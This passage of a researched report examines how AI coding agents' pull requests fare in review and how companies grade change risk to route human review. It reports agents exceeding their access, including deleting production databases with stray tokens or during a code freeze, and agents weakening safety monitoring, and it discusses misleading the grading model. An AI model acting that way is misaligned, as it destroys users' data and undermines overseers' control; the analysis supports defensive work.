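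The researchers separated disclosed agents from silent ones. A disclosed agent opens the pull request from its own account or signs it. A silent agent leaves traces only in the individual commits, usually under a developer's name. Silent agents accounted for 27,842 pull requests and disclosed agents for 10,779. Earlier studies that relied on accounts and signatures would have counted most of the silent group as human.

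Compared within the same repository and adjusted for size, tool and month, silent agents' pull requests were merged 4.0 percentage points less often than humans', and disclosed agents' were merged 10.4 points less often than humans'. Silent agents had the highest overall merge rate, at 87.4% compared with 78.9% for humans and 76.3% for disclosed agents, but they tend to work in repositories that merge nearly everything. In a smaller set that excluded demonstration projects and limited each repository's contribution, the gaps with humans were 2.1 points for silent agents and 8.4 for disclosed agents, and adjusting for the kind of change left both the same.

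Reviewers may be stricter when they can see that an agent wrote the change, or disclosed agents may work with less supervision. The results for Copilot fit either explanation. Maintainers merged 86.6% of pull requests when a developer submitted Copilot's commits and 70.3% when Copilot opened the pull request itself. The developers probably threw away some bad attempts before submitting. About three quarters of the refused pull requests from disclosed agents had no stated reason, so most refusals don't help show which explanation is right.

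Acceptance also doesn't show whether the infrastructure was any good, so the study compared 2,645 pairs of agent and human pull requests that changed Terraform files for Amazon's cloud. The pairs came from the same repositories and roughly the same time. The study looked for six "sustainability smells", patterns that may waste resources, such as oversized servers or logs kept forever. Agents introduced at least one in 10.4% of pull requests and humans in 10.3%. Agents could still be somewhat better or worse than humans, but the statistics make a huge difference unlikely.

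None of the six patterns covers open firewalls or deleted databases, but one, the lack of shared remote storage for Terraform's state file, does matter for safety. It appeared in 7.7% of agent pull requests and 7.6% of human ones. If each developer keeps a separate copy of the state, someone will eventually run Terraform with an old one, which is how the agent at DataTalks.Club destroyed a live database.

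A language model also labelled what each pull request did to the infrastructure, including whether it widened anyone's permissions and whether it could destroy a resource that holds data. These are the results for agents:

| Kind of change | Widens permissions | May destroy stored data |
|---|---|---|
| Change settings | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Create new infrastructure | 10.5% | 2.5% |
| Extend existing infrastructure | 24.1% | 5.6% |
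| Move to another platform or tool | 12.3% | 25.3% |
| Restructure without changing what runs | 2.0% | 15.2% |
| Remove resources | 1.7% | 27.9% |
| Upgrade versions | 1.1% | 3.4% |

The second column of figures is tentative because the sample that people labelled to test the model had only three cases of possible destruction, far too few to show how well it detects them. If the figures are roughly right, about one in seven restructuring changes might delete something with data in it, even though restructuring is supposed to leave the running system alone. Renaming a database without recording the move in Terraform is an example of such a change.

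The study did not establish that agents and humans widen permissions at different rates. The estimates were 14.2% for silent agents, 9.5% for disclosed agents and 9.8% for humans. Humans had the highest estimate for possibly destructive changes, at 8.5%. The kind of change seems to matter more than who made it. All these changes are to infrastructure files, so a rule based on file paths could easily give them the same grade, whereas a Terraform plan would reveal many of the dangerous ones.

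### Dependencies

Singla and colleagues found that agents chose package versions with known vulnerabilities somewhat more often than humans did (2.46% against 1.64%), and that the agents' choices were harder to repair, though the two groups may have had different tasks. The study covered 33,596 agent pull requests and 6,618 human ones from the AIDev collection, in which agents added or updated 37,574 packages and humans 40,110.

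Agents and humans introduced critical vulnerabilities at nearly the same rate, with 0.77 per 100 packages added or updated for agents and 0.76 for humans. Agents' choices introduced 290 critical vulnerabilities in total and humans' introduced 305; a single package version can have several. Agents introduced more vulnerabilities than humans in the less severe classes, including 629 rated high, compared with 284 for humans.

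It isn't clear how often agents add packages. Singla and colleagues counted 53,277 dependency changes by agents, of which 45%, or about 24,000, were additions. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) found only 2,128 new dependencies in 26,760 pull requests from the same collection, and only 345 of those pull requests (1.3%) added any. Twist and Zhang covered four programming languages and the other study covered seven package systems, but this can hardly explain an elevenfold difference, because the four languages account for 80% of the pull requests. At least one study's program for detecting new packages is probably missing many or counting many that aren't new. Until someone checks the two programs against each other, the vulnerability rates also deserve some caution.

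Twist and Zhang also report that the agents specified a version for 75% of the packages they added. This makes it harder for an unreviewed release to enter the project later. It doesn't make the chosen version safe, and a strict version number can keep a vulnerable package in place until somebody updates it.

### Security code

Research on security changes selects them by topic instead of by file. Siddiq and colleagues searched the titles and descriptions of the AIDev pull requests for words such as "password" and "vulnerability", then read the matches and kept 1,293 whose main purpose was security. The sample includes login features, vulnerability fixes and security settings, but it mostly misses dangerous edits that nobody thinks of as security work. For example, it would leave out the shop's faulty edit to the order page, because an agent would probably describe that edit as letting support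 staff see orders.

Maintainers merged 61.5% of the agents' closed security pull requests, compared with 77.3% of the agents' other pull requests. The median time to a decision was 3.92 hours for security pull requests and 0.11 hours for the others. The researchers compared these results with human pull requests from 198 of the same repositories, including 634 about security. Maintainers merged 79.2% of the human security pull requests and 83.5% of the other human ones. A security topic therefore seems to lower the merge rate by 15.8 percentage points for agents and 4.3 for humans, and the paper concludes that the effect is 3.7 times as large for agents.

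Most of that contrast probably comes from the mix of agents again. Codex has a very high merge rate, and only 1.3% of its pull requests were about security, so it dominates the non-security group and raises that group's merge rate. Within individual agents, the merge rate for security pull requests was 15.0 percentage points lower than for others for Claude Code, 5.9 lower for Copilot and 3.7 lower for Devin, but slightly higher for Cursor and Codex. Weighted by each agent's number of security pull requests, these gaps average about 4 points, nearly the same as the gap for humans. These figures don't show that reviewers distrust agents much more on security than on other changes, though reviewers may well distrust agents in general.

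Siddiq and colleagues also grouped the pull requests by the length of their descriptions. Among those with short and medium descriptions, they found no detectable difference in merge rates between security pull requests and others. Among those with long descriptions, security pull requests merged less often (53.4% against 60.2%). Three quarters of the closed security pull requests were in the long group.

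The extra waiting time seems to reflect closer review. Security pull requests received an average of 2.5 comments, compared with 1.0 for other pull requests, and more than twice as many formal review actions. New security features, such as a login method, waited longest, with a median of 9.95 hours. Changes to security settings took less than an hour. Some of these changes may deserve more time, since changing one word in an access rule can expose as much as a badly written login page.

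More attention doesn't guarantee that reviewers catch the faults. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) used different search words and a language model's check to select 675 security pull requests from the same AIDev data. They ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known dangerous patterns, on the code before and after each change. In 104 cases (15.4%), a change meant to improve security added at least one warning. The most common warning was for text-matching patterns that an attacker can use to slow a program down. Others were for code that could let an attacker run commands on the server or read files outside the intended folder.

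Combining the results for each agent gives new warnings in about 14% of the merged pull requests and 13% of the rejected ones, so maintainers rejected changes with warnings about as often as those without. That doesn't prove that reviewers missed real vulnerabilities, since many such warnings are harmless and the study didn't test whether anyone could exploit them. The study also has no human-written pull requests for comparison, so we can't tell whether 15.4% is high.

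Kraishan's study includes a human comparison group, though it covers all kinds of pull requests and uses simpler patterns. Among 8,933 pull requests in three programming languages, 2.9% of those by agents and 4.6% of those by humans contained a suspicious pattern, such as a password written into the code. Claude Code was the exception among the agents at 9.5%, but its median pull request changed 495 lines, against 52 for humans, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

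### Migrations and reverts

There is no comparable evidence for schema migrations, where a one-line mistake can do the most lasting damage. A study would need to find the migration files in agents' pull requests, work out which ones delete or rewrite data, and check what happened after they ran. The first two steps are feasible with AIDev, but the third is hard because public repositories rarely show what is in the live database. The infrastructure study's figures on possible destruction are the nearest substitute, but they cover whole databases and disks, not individual columns.

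There is some evidence on reverts, though nobody seems to have broken it down by kind of file. Kraishan followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and looked for commits that seemed to undo earlier work:

| Group | Merged pull requests | Followed by a revert |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| Humans | about 3,000 | 11.5% |
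| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from humans by more than chance would explain. The five agents together have a rate of about 7.7%, well below the human rate. Without Codex, the other four have a rate of about 13%, slightly above the human rate. Whether agents' code looks safer or more dangerous than people's therefore depends on whether Codex is included.

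The measure is rough. For each pull request, Kraishan checked the file it had changed most and counted any commit whose message looked like a revert. That commit might have undone someone else's change to the same file, so busy files will have more reverts whoever edits them. The measure also misses faults that developers fixed without a revert. In a mixed change, the most-changed file is usually application code, so the measure would often miss a team later restoring one line of a workflow.

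The human pull requests came from 810 repositories that agents also used, while more than half of the agents' pull requests came from other repositories. Codex's low rate may therefore reflect the simple, repetitive work that some projects gave it.

### Commands on live systems

The best-known disasters with coding agents didn't come from merged files. At PocketOS in April 2026, an agent that was supposed to be working on a test system deleted the production database using a token from an unrelated file. The deletion didn't go through a pull request, so a path rule, a file-history score or a language model reading changes would have had nothing to grade.

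An edit to a file normally waits in a branch for tests and review, and it doesn't affect customers' data until someone merges and deploys it. A command takes effect immediately, with whatever permissions the agent has. The database deletion at SaaStr during a code freeze shows how easily people can confuse the two. A freeze is a rule about changes to the software, and the agent still had access to the database.

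Different precautions apply to commands. At PocketOS, a token that worked only on the test system would have prevented the deletion. So would a hosting provider that asked a person to confirm before it deleted a volume with backups on it. Backups the agent couldn't reach saved the data, though such backups don't prevent a deletion.

The distinction between editing a file and running a command isn't always clear. A workflow edit can run on the build machine before anyone reviews it, and a migration file becomes a command to the database when it is run. In October 2026, OpenAI described cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Grading files can help with that kind of problem only if the monitoring settings are in files and the agent has no other way to change them.

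A team can grade more of an agent's dangerous actions if it removes the agent's direct access. If the shop's agent has no login to the live database, it has to write a migration to delete a column, and the migration goes through a pull request like any other change. Once someone approves it, the pipeline runs the migration with its own credentials. This slows urgent repairs. It also gives the pipeline more power, so the workflow files need stricter protection than before. The agent could still find a forgotten token, as the agent at PocketOS did.

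## How do organisations use risk grades to decide who reviews a change?

Even when all of an agent's changes go through pull requests, the team still has to decide which ones a person will read. Several companies now use risk grades for this, mostly to let low-risk changes skip human review. Meta's system, the largest with published results, uses fixed rules about file paths and legal scope to exclude some changes from automatic approval, then applies a risk score and a language model to the rest.

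### Meta's RADAR

RADAR stands for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review. As Adams and colleagues describe it, a bot's change normally goes through five steps, and failing any check sends it to a human reviewer:

1. RADAR sorts the change by author and source. Bots' changes have three sources. A deterministic codemod is a program that makes a fixed kind of edit in many places. An AI codemod has a language model write each edit. A runbook is a stored prompt that tells Meta's coding agent how to do a routine job, such as removing dead code.
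2. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on financial reporting) and code that requires additional reviews.
3. RADAR compares the change's risk score with a threshold. Changes from runbooks on an approved list qualify if they are among the safest 50% of changes. For other AI sources, the limit is the safest 20%.
4. A language model reads the edits and rejects the change if it finds any risk signal.
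5. The change lands after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

Changes written by people go through a similar process, but by default only the safest 5% qualify. The author must have a suitable role and be in an on-call rotation, and the change can't touch blocklisted files. If these conditions are met, the author can land the change immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. A change that also meets stricter criteria doesn't need review.

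Bots probably get the looser limits because a runbook repeats one narrow job, which gives Meta a record to check. Over the previous 60 days, a runbook must have caused no incidents, had few reverts and few rejections, and landed a minimum number of changes. Meta also caps the number of changes each runbook can land per day, with caps of up to 2,000. It permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. It also excludes any runbook with "test" in its name, so that bots don't alter tests unsupervised.

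A runbook with no recorded incidents may still be risky. After 300 changes without an incident, its true incident rate could still be as high as about 1% (the usual rule of thumb puts the upper limit at 3 ÷ 300), which is six times the average rate in Meta's 2024 experiment. Adams and colleagues don't give the minimum number of changes that Meta requires.

Deterministic codemods are exempt from the risk score and the language model, because engineers approve the program once instead of checking each edit. Each organisation within Meta can set its own thresholds, and one has relaxed its limit for bots so much that the score hardly matters.

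### Path vetoes and semantic scores

RADAR's exclusions work as a veto. However safe a change looks to the risk score or the language model, it can't land automatically if it touches excluded code. (The paper is inconsistent here. In one place it credits the language model with approving changes that simpler checks might flag, but elsewhere it requires every check to pass.)

This order works well because path rules protect files where failures are rare but disastrous, and scores are better than path rules at distinguishing among the thousands of ordinary code changes.

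The shop's fax migration could pass every check except a file blocklist. Removing unused fields is typical work for a runbook, and neither the score nor the language model would be likely to flag it. A one-line blocklist entry for the migrations folder would send the change to a person. Adams and colleagues mention file blocklists only for people's changes, so bots' changes may face weaker path checks. A team copying RADAR for its agents should probably apply the blocklist to changes from both bots and people.

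Requiring a change to pass several checks stops more harmful changes but also delays more harmless ones. Suppose three checks each stop 60% of harmful changes and 10% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, together they stop 94% of the harmful changes (1 − 0.4³) and 27% of the harmless ones (1 − 0.9³). In practice, a score and a language model trained on similar data will often miss the same changes, so the combined checks will stop fewer harmful changes than this. A path veto is useful partly because its errors are different.

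### RADAR's incident rate

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues at Meta report that the merged changes had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the production incident rate of other changes.

That gap doesn't measure how good the grader is, because the changes RADAR handles were already unlikely to cause harm. Suppose 400 of the shop's 1,000 weekly changes are formatting and help-page edits, and only one of those is harmful, while the other 600 include 19 harmful changes. A grader that tossed a coin for each of the 400 would approve about 200, of which 0.5 would be harmful on average, a rate of 0.25%. The rate among the remaining 800 would be 2.4%, about ten times higher, even though the grader chose which of the 400 to approve at random.

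Meta's risk score predicts incidents better than chance. In the 2024 experiment, the half of changes it rated safest contained 11.5% of the incidents, so their incident rate was about an eighth of the other half's. But the published comparison doesn't separate the effects of the score, the language model, the exclusions and the routine nature of the bots' work. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random.

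The fraction is also uncertain because the paper calculates the rates out of all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it didn't land. If those never landed at all, they couldn't have caused incidents, and the incident rate per landed change would be closer to 1/31 of the rate for other changes.

The results do support the narrower conclusion that Meta could land hundreds of thousands of selected changes without routine human review and have few incidents among them. Experts examined those incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them, though this is a judgement in hindsight by the company that built the system.

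Meta relaxed one threshold during the rollout, from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. The approval rate afterwards was 60.31%, but the paper gives no earlier rate, so the gain is unknown. The paper also reports that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so this may mean human-reviewed changes took three or four times as long.

### Vercel's trial

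Vercel, a web-hosting company, uses a language model for most of the grading. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) is the company's own report on the system, which it runs on its own products. The repository includes Vercel's documentation, sign-up flow and customer dashboards. Before the trial, people had approved more than half of its pull requests without a comment.

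Two fixed rules apply first. A change to 100 or more files is always high risk, and changes to paths protected by CODEOWNERS always need human review. For everything else, Google's Gemini model reads the edit, title and description and labels the change high or low risk. It should label changes to login code, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure as high risk, and styling, tests, documentation, refactors and switched-off features as low risk.

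The model has to quote lines from the edit before it gives a label, and it labels the change low if it finds no evidence of risk. The medical standard has the opposite default. Defaulting to low is weak protection against changes like the fax migration, where no line in the edit revealed the danger. The data integrity category would probably still catch the migration, since Vercel reports that the model labels 93% of such changes high. Stopping the other 7% would require a protected path.

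Vercel introduced the system in three phases. In the first, the model labelled changes but the labels didn't affect merging, and the team spent about three weeks improving the prompt. In the second, engineers saw the labels and could report mistakes. In the third, low-risk changes could merge without a human reviewer. Vercel decided in advance to stop if the revert rate exceeded 5.1% (three times its usual 1.7%), if deployment rollbacks exceeded 7.2 a week, or if the engineers turned against the system.

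Nobody reverted any of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review. Of the 513 that people reviewed anyway, two (0.39%) were later reverted. At that rate, 671 changes would lead to 2.6 reverts on average, and to none about 7% of the time, so the difference could easily be chance. Authors also chose which changes to send for review, and may have picked the ones they were less sure about.

The trial was probably too short to detect slow failures. At the repository's usual pace, 671 unreviewed merges take about three weeks, which is how long the fax migration took to cause any trouble.

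One rollback did involve an incident, after a human reviewed and approved a change that the model had correctly labelled high risk. Each reviewer had about 5 pull requests a week instead of 13, which left more time for high-risk changes. On large high-risk changes, the wait for a first review fell from 24.7 to 9.0 hours. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%, but cursory approvals of high-risk changes remained almost as common (11.9%, down from 12.4%).

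Phamous and colleagues also describe defences against text written to mislead the model. The software removes invisible characters, never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors, and sends the change to a human reviewer if the model's answer is invalid. They write that a successful attack would at worst get one low-risk change approved. That seems too optimistic, because an attacker would want the model to label a dangerous change low-risk. The protected paths limit the damage if that happens.

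### Ona's six conditions

Ona, which sells automation for coding agents, uses a list of conditions that is close to a list of consequence classes. In Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, the company describes when its AI reviewer can approve a change alone. The change must have fewer than 1,000 edited lines and must not touch any of the following:

- Protocol Buffers files
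- database migrations
- infrastructure or CI configuration
- login or permission logic
- audit logs or monitoring

Authors can't grade their own changes. The AI reviewer can still send a change to a person even if the change meets every condition. A person always clicks the merge button but doesn't have to read the code. A senior manager must approve any changes to the conditions, the prompt or the AI model.

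Ona wrote the policy after spending two weeks looking for pull requests where human reviewers added nothing except approval. This is an easy way to find wasted reviews, but it can't distinguish a harmless change from one whose fault the reviewer missed. For example, the colleague who approved the fax migration also added nothing except approval. The conditions also leave out lockfiles, and Stark gives a dependency update as an example of a change that needs little attention.

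Ona reports that the median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes, and that merges in a four-week period rose from 1,316 to 4,149. It also changed how it assigned reviewers at the same time. Ona published no revert or incident figures, so its results cover only speed.

### Cursor's routing

Cursor sells a configurable version of this process. A team can set the highest risk level that the agent may approve, and the agent can also use findings from Cursor's other AI reviewers. The agent withholds approval if one of those reviewers has started but doesn't finish within about eight minutes. But if a reviewer never started or skipped the latest version, the agent decides without it, so a team that relies on the security reviewer needs that reviewer to run on every commit.

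The policy files in a team's folders take priority over the risk threshold, so they can loosen or tighten it. Other settings are outside the repository, where every member can edit them on Cursor's Team plans but only administrators can on Enterprise plans. If the shop used a Team plan, a programmer could raise the approval threshold without opening a pull request.

The agent requests a particular reviewer only if CODEOWNERS lists them for a changed path, they recently changed one of the files, or the team's instructions name them. This avoids bothering people who know nothing about the code, but a new file in a folder without an owner could be left without a reviewer.

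### GitLab's minimum grades

Instead of a veto, a team can give each sensitive area a minimum grade. GitLab's *MR Risk Assessment for Duo Code Review*, a proposal for the company's code-hosting product, calculates the grade as follows:

final grade = max(grade from the score, minimum for the area)

Migrations, login code, infrastructure and personal data get at least "high", while cryptography and payments get at least "critical". A semantic score can raise a grade but never lower it below the minimum. The fax migration is therefore graded high even if its score is low, and critical if its score is critical, perhaps because other services use the table. The proposal detects some areas by their content as well as their paths, so it might also detect payment code in an unexpected folder.

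A person can override the grade by giving a written reason. For now, the grade would only inform reviewers, and GitLab leaves its use for choosing reviewers to a separate proposal. Before using it that way, GitLab would need to change the rule that the program grades each change only once. When someone adds commits after the assessment, the program shows how many but doesn't update the grade. If low grades allowed automatic approval, an agent could open a pull request with a help-page correction and add the migration afterwards.

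### Cloudflare's size-and-path tree

Cloudflare grades changes to decide how many AI reviewers to use, not whether a human should review them. The rules in Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), an account of its internal system, run in this order:

1. If the change touches more than 50 files or any path that looks related to security, it gets a full review by seven or more AI agents.
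2. If it has at most 10 edited lines in at most 20 files, it gets two agents.
3. If it has at most 100 edited lines in at most 20 files, it gets four agents.
4. Anything else gets a full review.

The one-line fax migration would get two agents, unless its file path suggested it was related to security. The average review costs $0.20 at the lowest level and $1.68 at the highest, so fully reviewing every migration would add only about $1.50 per migration.

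Cloudflare's system filters out lockfiles before the agents review a change, which saves money but hides new versions of indirect dependencies from them. The system normally filters out files marked as generated too. It keeps migrations, which many tools mark as generated, because their schema changes need checking.

The AI reviewers can block a merge if they find a critical problem. A human reviewer can force approval by commenting "break glass", and reviewers did this 288 times in the first month, on 0.6% of changes. The low rate suggests that engineers could work with the system, but it doesn't show how often the AI reviewers were right, because engineers may have changed harmless code just to satisfy them. Cloudflare also warns that the AI reviewers can flag a change to an interface but can't confirm that every program using it has been updated.

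The designs differ most in their defaults and in what people can override:

| Design | Order of checks | Default | What people can override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's RADAR | Source, exclusions, risk score, language model | Human review if any check fails | A person can reject a bot's change before it lands |
| Vercel | File count and protected paths, then a model | Low if the model finds no evidence of risk | Authors can request a review of a low-risk change |
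| Ona | Six conditions and an AI review | Human review if any condition fails | A person decides whether to merge |
| Cursor | Policy files, AI findings and risk threshold | No approval if policies conflict unclearly | Team plan members can edit the settings |
| GitLab (proposal) | Score and minimum grade, whichever is higher | At least the area's minimum | Anyone reviewing can correct the grade with a written reason |
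| Cloudflare | File count and security paths, then lines | Full AI review | A human reviewer can force approval |

### Choosing the reviewer

Human review of a risky change helps only if the reviewer can find the fault. Paraspatki and colleagues tested ways of choosing reviewers in two randomised experiments at Meta, both on changes with high risk scores.

The first experiment lasted five weeks and covered 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5%, excluding configuration changes. About half went through the usual review. The rest went through the workflow with an extra reviewer and a warning, which authors could bypass by giving a reason.

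With the extra reviewer, changes received 6.2% more comments, and authors abandoned 13.1% more of them. The number of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.6%, while the time from publishing to landing rose by only 0.45%. Because Meta assigned the changes at random, the new workflow almost certainly caused these differences.

It is less clear whether the workflow prevented harm, because the experiment didn't measure incidents. A lower final score may mean that the author fixed a fault, but rewording the title or test plan might also lower it, since the model's input includes both. In Meta's 2024 test, 80 of the roughly 9,050 riskiest changes caused incidents. At that rate, each half of this experiment would have had about 70 incidents, so even if it had measured them, only a large reduction would have stood out from chance.

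The second experiment compared two programs for picking the extra reviewer, on 5,372 changes over two weeks. The older program predicted who would respond. Engineers complained that it often suggested people who didn't know the code, so Meta trained a new one to favour people who had paid attention to the author's earlier changes (35% of the target score), had worked on the same files (25%) and had made useful comments. The new program's reviewers commented 9.9% more and accepted 7.8% more changes. There was no detectable difference in final risk scores or rejections.

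More acceptances could mean that the reviewers understood the changes better, or that they knew and trusted the authors. Neither program would likely help with the fax column, because the right reviewer was in the accounting department and had probably never worked on the shop's migrations. The shop could solve this with a path rule that requires accounting to review changes to customer tables.

### Grading the author

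A team can also base review on who made the change. In March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that senior engineers there would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers, according to *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026).

Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, in a statement that *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates to 11 March. Amazon acknowledges AI involvement in only one of the incidents, in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It says that none of them involved AI-written code.

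Other reports describe measures that depend on which system a change affects. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites CNBC's report that a senior vice president planned "controlled friction" for deployments to the most critical parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for critical systems. Roytburg also cites the Financial Times's finding that someone deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes from a document before the meeting about the outages. These reports don't establish whether the sign-off rule ever existed.

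Such a rule would grade risk imprecisely and take up a lot of senior engineers' time. If junior and mid-level programmers made 600 of the shop's 1,000 weekly changes with AI, and each sign-off took 10 minutes, senior engineers would spend 100 hours a week on sign-offs, including those for spelling corrections. Checking only the 150 changes that touch a high-risk path would take 25 hours. The rule also wouldn't apply if a senior engineer's agent dropped the fax column.

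The rule would also require knowing which changes involved AI, which is hard because many agents work under a developer's name. An extra sign-off would give engineers a reason to hide their use of AI.

An author's record may still be informative, as a team's past outages were at ING. At Meta, the frequency with which an author had changed the same files added little to the change-level score, although this measures familiarity with the files, not seniority. GitLab's proposal would count AI authorship as one of many signals, and might later weight each AI tool by its history of incidents and reverts.

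RADAR already does something similar with runbooks, and this is a more promising way to use authorship than looking at job titles. An agent can repeat the same job thousands of times, so a company can count the agent's failures. But the record applies only to that kind of job. If a runbook has safely removed 5,000 unused functions, that is little evidence that it can safely drop a database column.

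## Why is it hard to test which score predicts harmful agent changes?

A team choosing between a path rule, a statistical score and a language model needs to know which best flags the agent changes that later do harm. No published study seems to have tested this. The closest study from 2026 is *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, which scores 33,707 agent pull requests when they are opened, using simple facts such as file types and the size of the edit. The 20% that its model ranks highest include 69% of the pull requests that later need the most review effort, about three and a half times as many as a random 20% would. But review effort doesn't measure harm. The shop's fax migration took a colleague very little effort to approve, so a model that predicts effort accurately would rank it near the bottom.

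Meta and Prime Video can link changes to incidents but haven't published separate results for agent changes. Public collections that identify the agents don't record incidents. *AIDev* (2026) describes the collection behind much of the research on agents. Its open questions include how well the paths of the changed files predict rejection or review effort, and which agent changes reach production and stay there without a revert or an urgent fix.

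### Six outcomes

Researchers have to pick something to predict, and each candidate misses some harm and counts some harmless changes:

| Outcome | Harm it misses | Harmless changes it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Every fault that reviewers overlook | Duplicates and features nobody wanted |
| Failed build | Faults that no test covers | Changes whose authors fix them before the merge |
| Revert | Faults that developers repair with new code | Precautionary reverts and changes of plan |
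| Later bug fix | Undiscovered bugs, and fixes that nobody can trace back | Trivial bugs, and innocent edits to the same lines |
| Vulnerability | Unknown flaws, and all harm unrelated to security | Warnings about code that nobody can exploit |
| Production incident | Slow or silent damage that nobody reports | Changes that only exposed an older defect |

The fax migration passed its tests and review and contained no vulnerability, so it would probably count as harmful only in a record of incidents, and only if the accounting department reported the failed export. But Adams and colleagues point out that engineers sometimes fix a fault without declaring an incident, and that when several changes land close together, it can be hard to tell which one caused the fault.

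The same code can look more or less risky depending on which outcome is measured. Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), who work at Google, studied a year of changes at an unnamed company for *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*. Compared with human-written C++ changes, AI-generated ones drew 1.92 times as many review threads that blocked the merge, and their builds failed about 1.3 times as often. But developers reverted them only about 0.9 times as often. AI authorship would therefore raise a score that predicts blocked reviews and slightly lower one that predicts reverts.

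Tran and colleagues infer that tests and reviewers catch the fatal errors before or during deployment. That may be so, but the AI-generated changes also contained more new code, which fewer other programs rely on. They were also larger, and larger changes would attract more comments regardless of who wrote them. The study also found that memory use, which none of the six outcomes measures, grew about 8% more over the year in functions written mostly by AI than in those written mostly by people.

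Studies can measure even the same outcome differently. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits. Kraishan used a looser measure of reverts and found a rate of 10.5% for Claude Code's pull requests.

### Tracing a bug to its source

Most studies of later bug fixes rely on SZZ, a method that attributes a bug to whichever commit last changed the lines the fix alters. Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, tested it on 200 fixes to the Linux kernel, where developers often record which commit introduced the bug. SZZ had a precision of 0.49 and a recall of 0.60, so about half of the commits it identified had not introduced the bug, and it missed two fifths of those that had. Two decades of refinements had raised the F1 only from 0.54 to 0.64. A language-model agent that takes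 short phrases from the fix and searches earlier commits for them reached 0.81, so future studies could label bug-introducing commits much more accurately.

Part of the difficulty is that a bug fix can't always be traced back to the change that caused the bug. *AgentSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17.47% of bug fixes in a Linux dataset didn't delete or modify any lines, and that in another 7.20% the fault was in a different file from the fix.

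These gaps probably affect some consequence classes far more than others. Teams usually repair a bad migration by adding another migration in a new file, so SZZ has no old line to trace. If the shop repaired the accounting script instead, SZZ would trace the fault to the last edit to that script. The test would then count a false alarm against a path rule that had correctly graded the fax migration as high risk.

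Researchers disagree about how much such errors matter. Mockus and colleagues write that low tracing accuracy has an "enormous impact" on prediction, citing a 2019 study by Fan and colleagues. *SZZ in the time of Pull Requests* (2022) summarizes the same study as finding that mislabelled changes significantly reduced accuracy with one variant of SZZ, but not considerably with two others. When comparing scores, where the errors fall matters more than how many there are. Random errors would make every score look worse, whereas errors concentrated in migrations would count against the scores that flag migrations.

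Searching for bug fixes is also unreliable. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) identifies fixes by keywords and concludes that agents' contributions don't carry a higher risk of defects. But a keyword search depends on how people and agents word their messages, and *Agent or Human?* (2026) found that message length was the biggest difference between human and agent commits.

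Many bugs also take a long time to appear. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) cites delays from one day to more than 11 years, with medians usually close to 90 days or less. If a project's median is 90 days, a study that stops after 90 days would count half of the defective changes as clean.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

Incidents avoid most of the tracing problem if responders record the cause, but they are rare. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 changes, of which 100 are harmful. A score holds back the riskiest 10% and catches 42 of the harmful ones:

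| | Held back | Let through | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 42 | 58 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,958 | 89,942 | 99,900 |
| All | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |

About one held change in 238 is harmful (10,000 ÷ 42), compared with one in 1,552 of those let through. The score is useful, since a held change is about 6.5 times as likely to do harm. But a reviewer who reads 20 held changes a day would see a harmful one only about every 12 working days, and might well have stopped looking closely by then. The real figure in Meta's 2024 experiment was only somewhat better, with the best model holding back 140 changes for each incident it caught.

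Overall accuracy doesn't help, because a program that let every change through would be right 99.9% of the time, compared with about 90% for this score.

Because harmful changes are rare, it is also hard to tell which of two scores is better. Suppose a second score, also holding back 10%, catches 36 harmful changes instead of 42. Both scores catch the same 30, the first alone catches another 12, and the second alone another 6. Only those 18 changes help show which score is better. If the scores were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would still occur by chance about 24% of the time. With three times as much data and the same proportions, the split would be 36 to 18, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

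Testing which score predicts harmful agent changes takes 300,000 changes. A company that lands 1,000 a week would need almost six years to collect them. Meta, where engineers submit tens of thousands a day, could do it in weeks. So the evidence will have to come from a few very large companies, or from several smaller ones that pool their records.

### Weighing harms by size

So far, every harmful change has counted the same. Suppose instead that 90 of the 100 harmful changes each cost 5 hours of repair work and the other 10 each cost 500 hours, for a total of 5,450 hours. A path rule that holds back 10% of changes might catch fewer harmful ones than the statistical score but more of the expensive ones:

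| | Small harms caught | Large harms caught | Capture rate | Hours of harm caught | Share of all hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical score | 40 | 2 | 42% | 1,200 | 22% |
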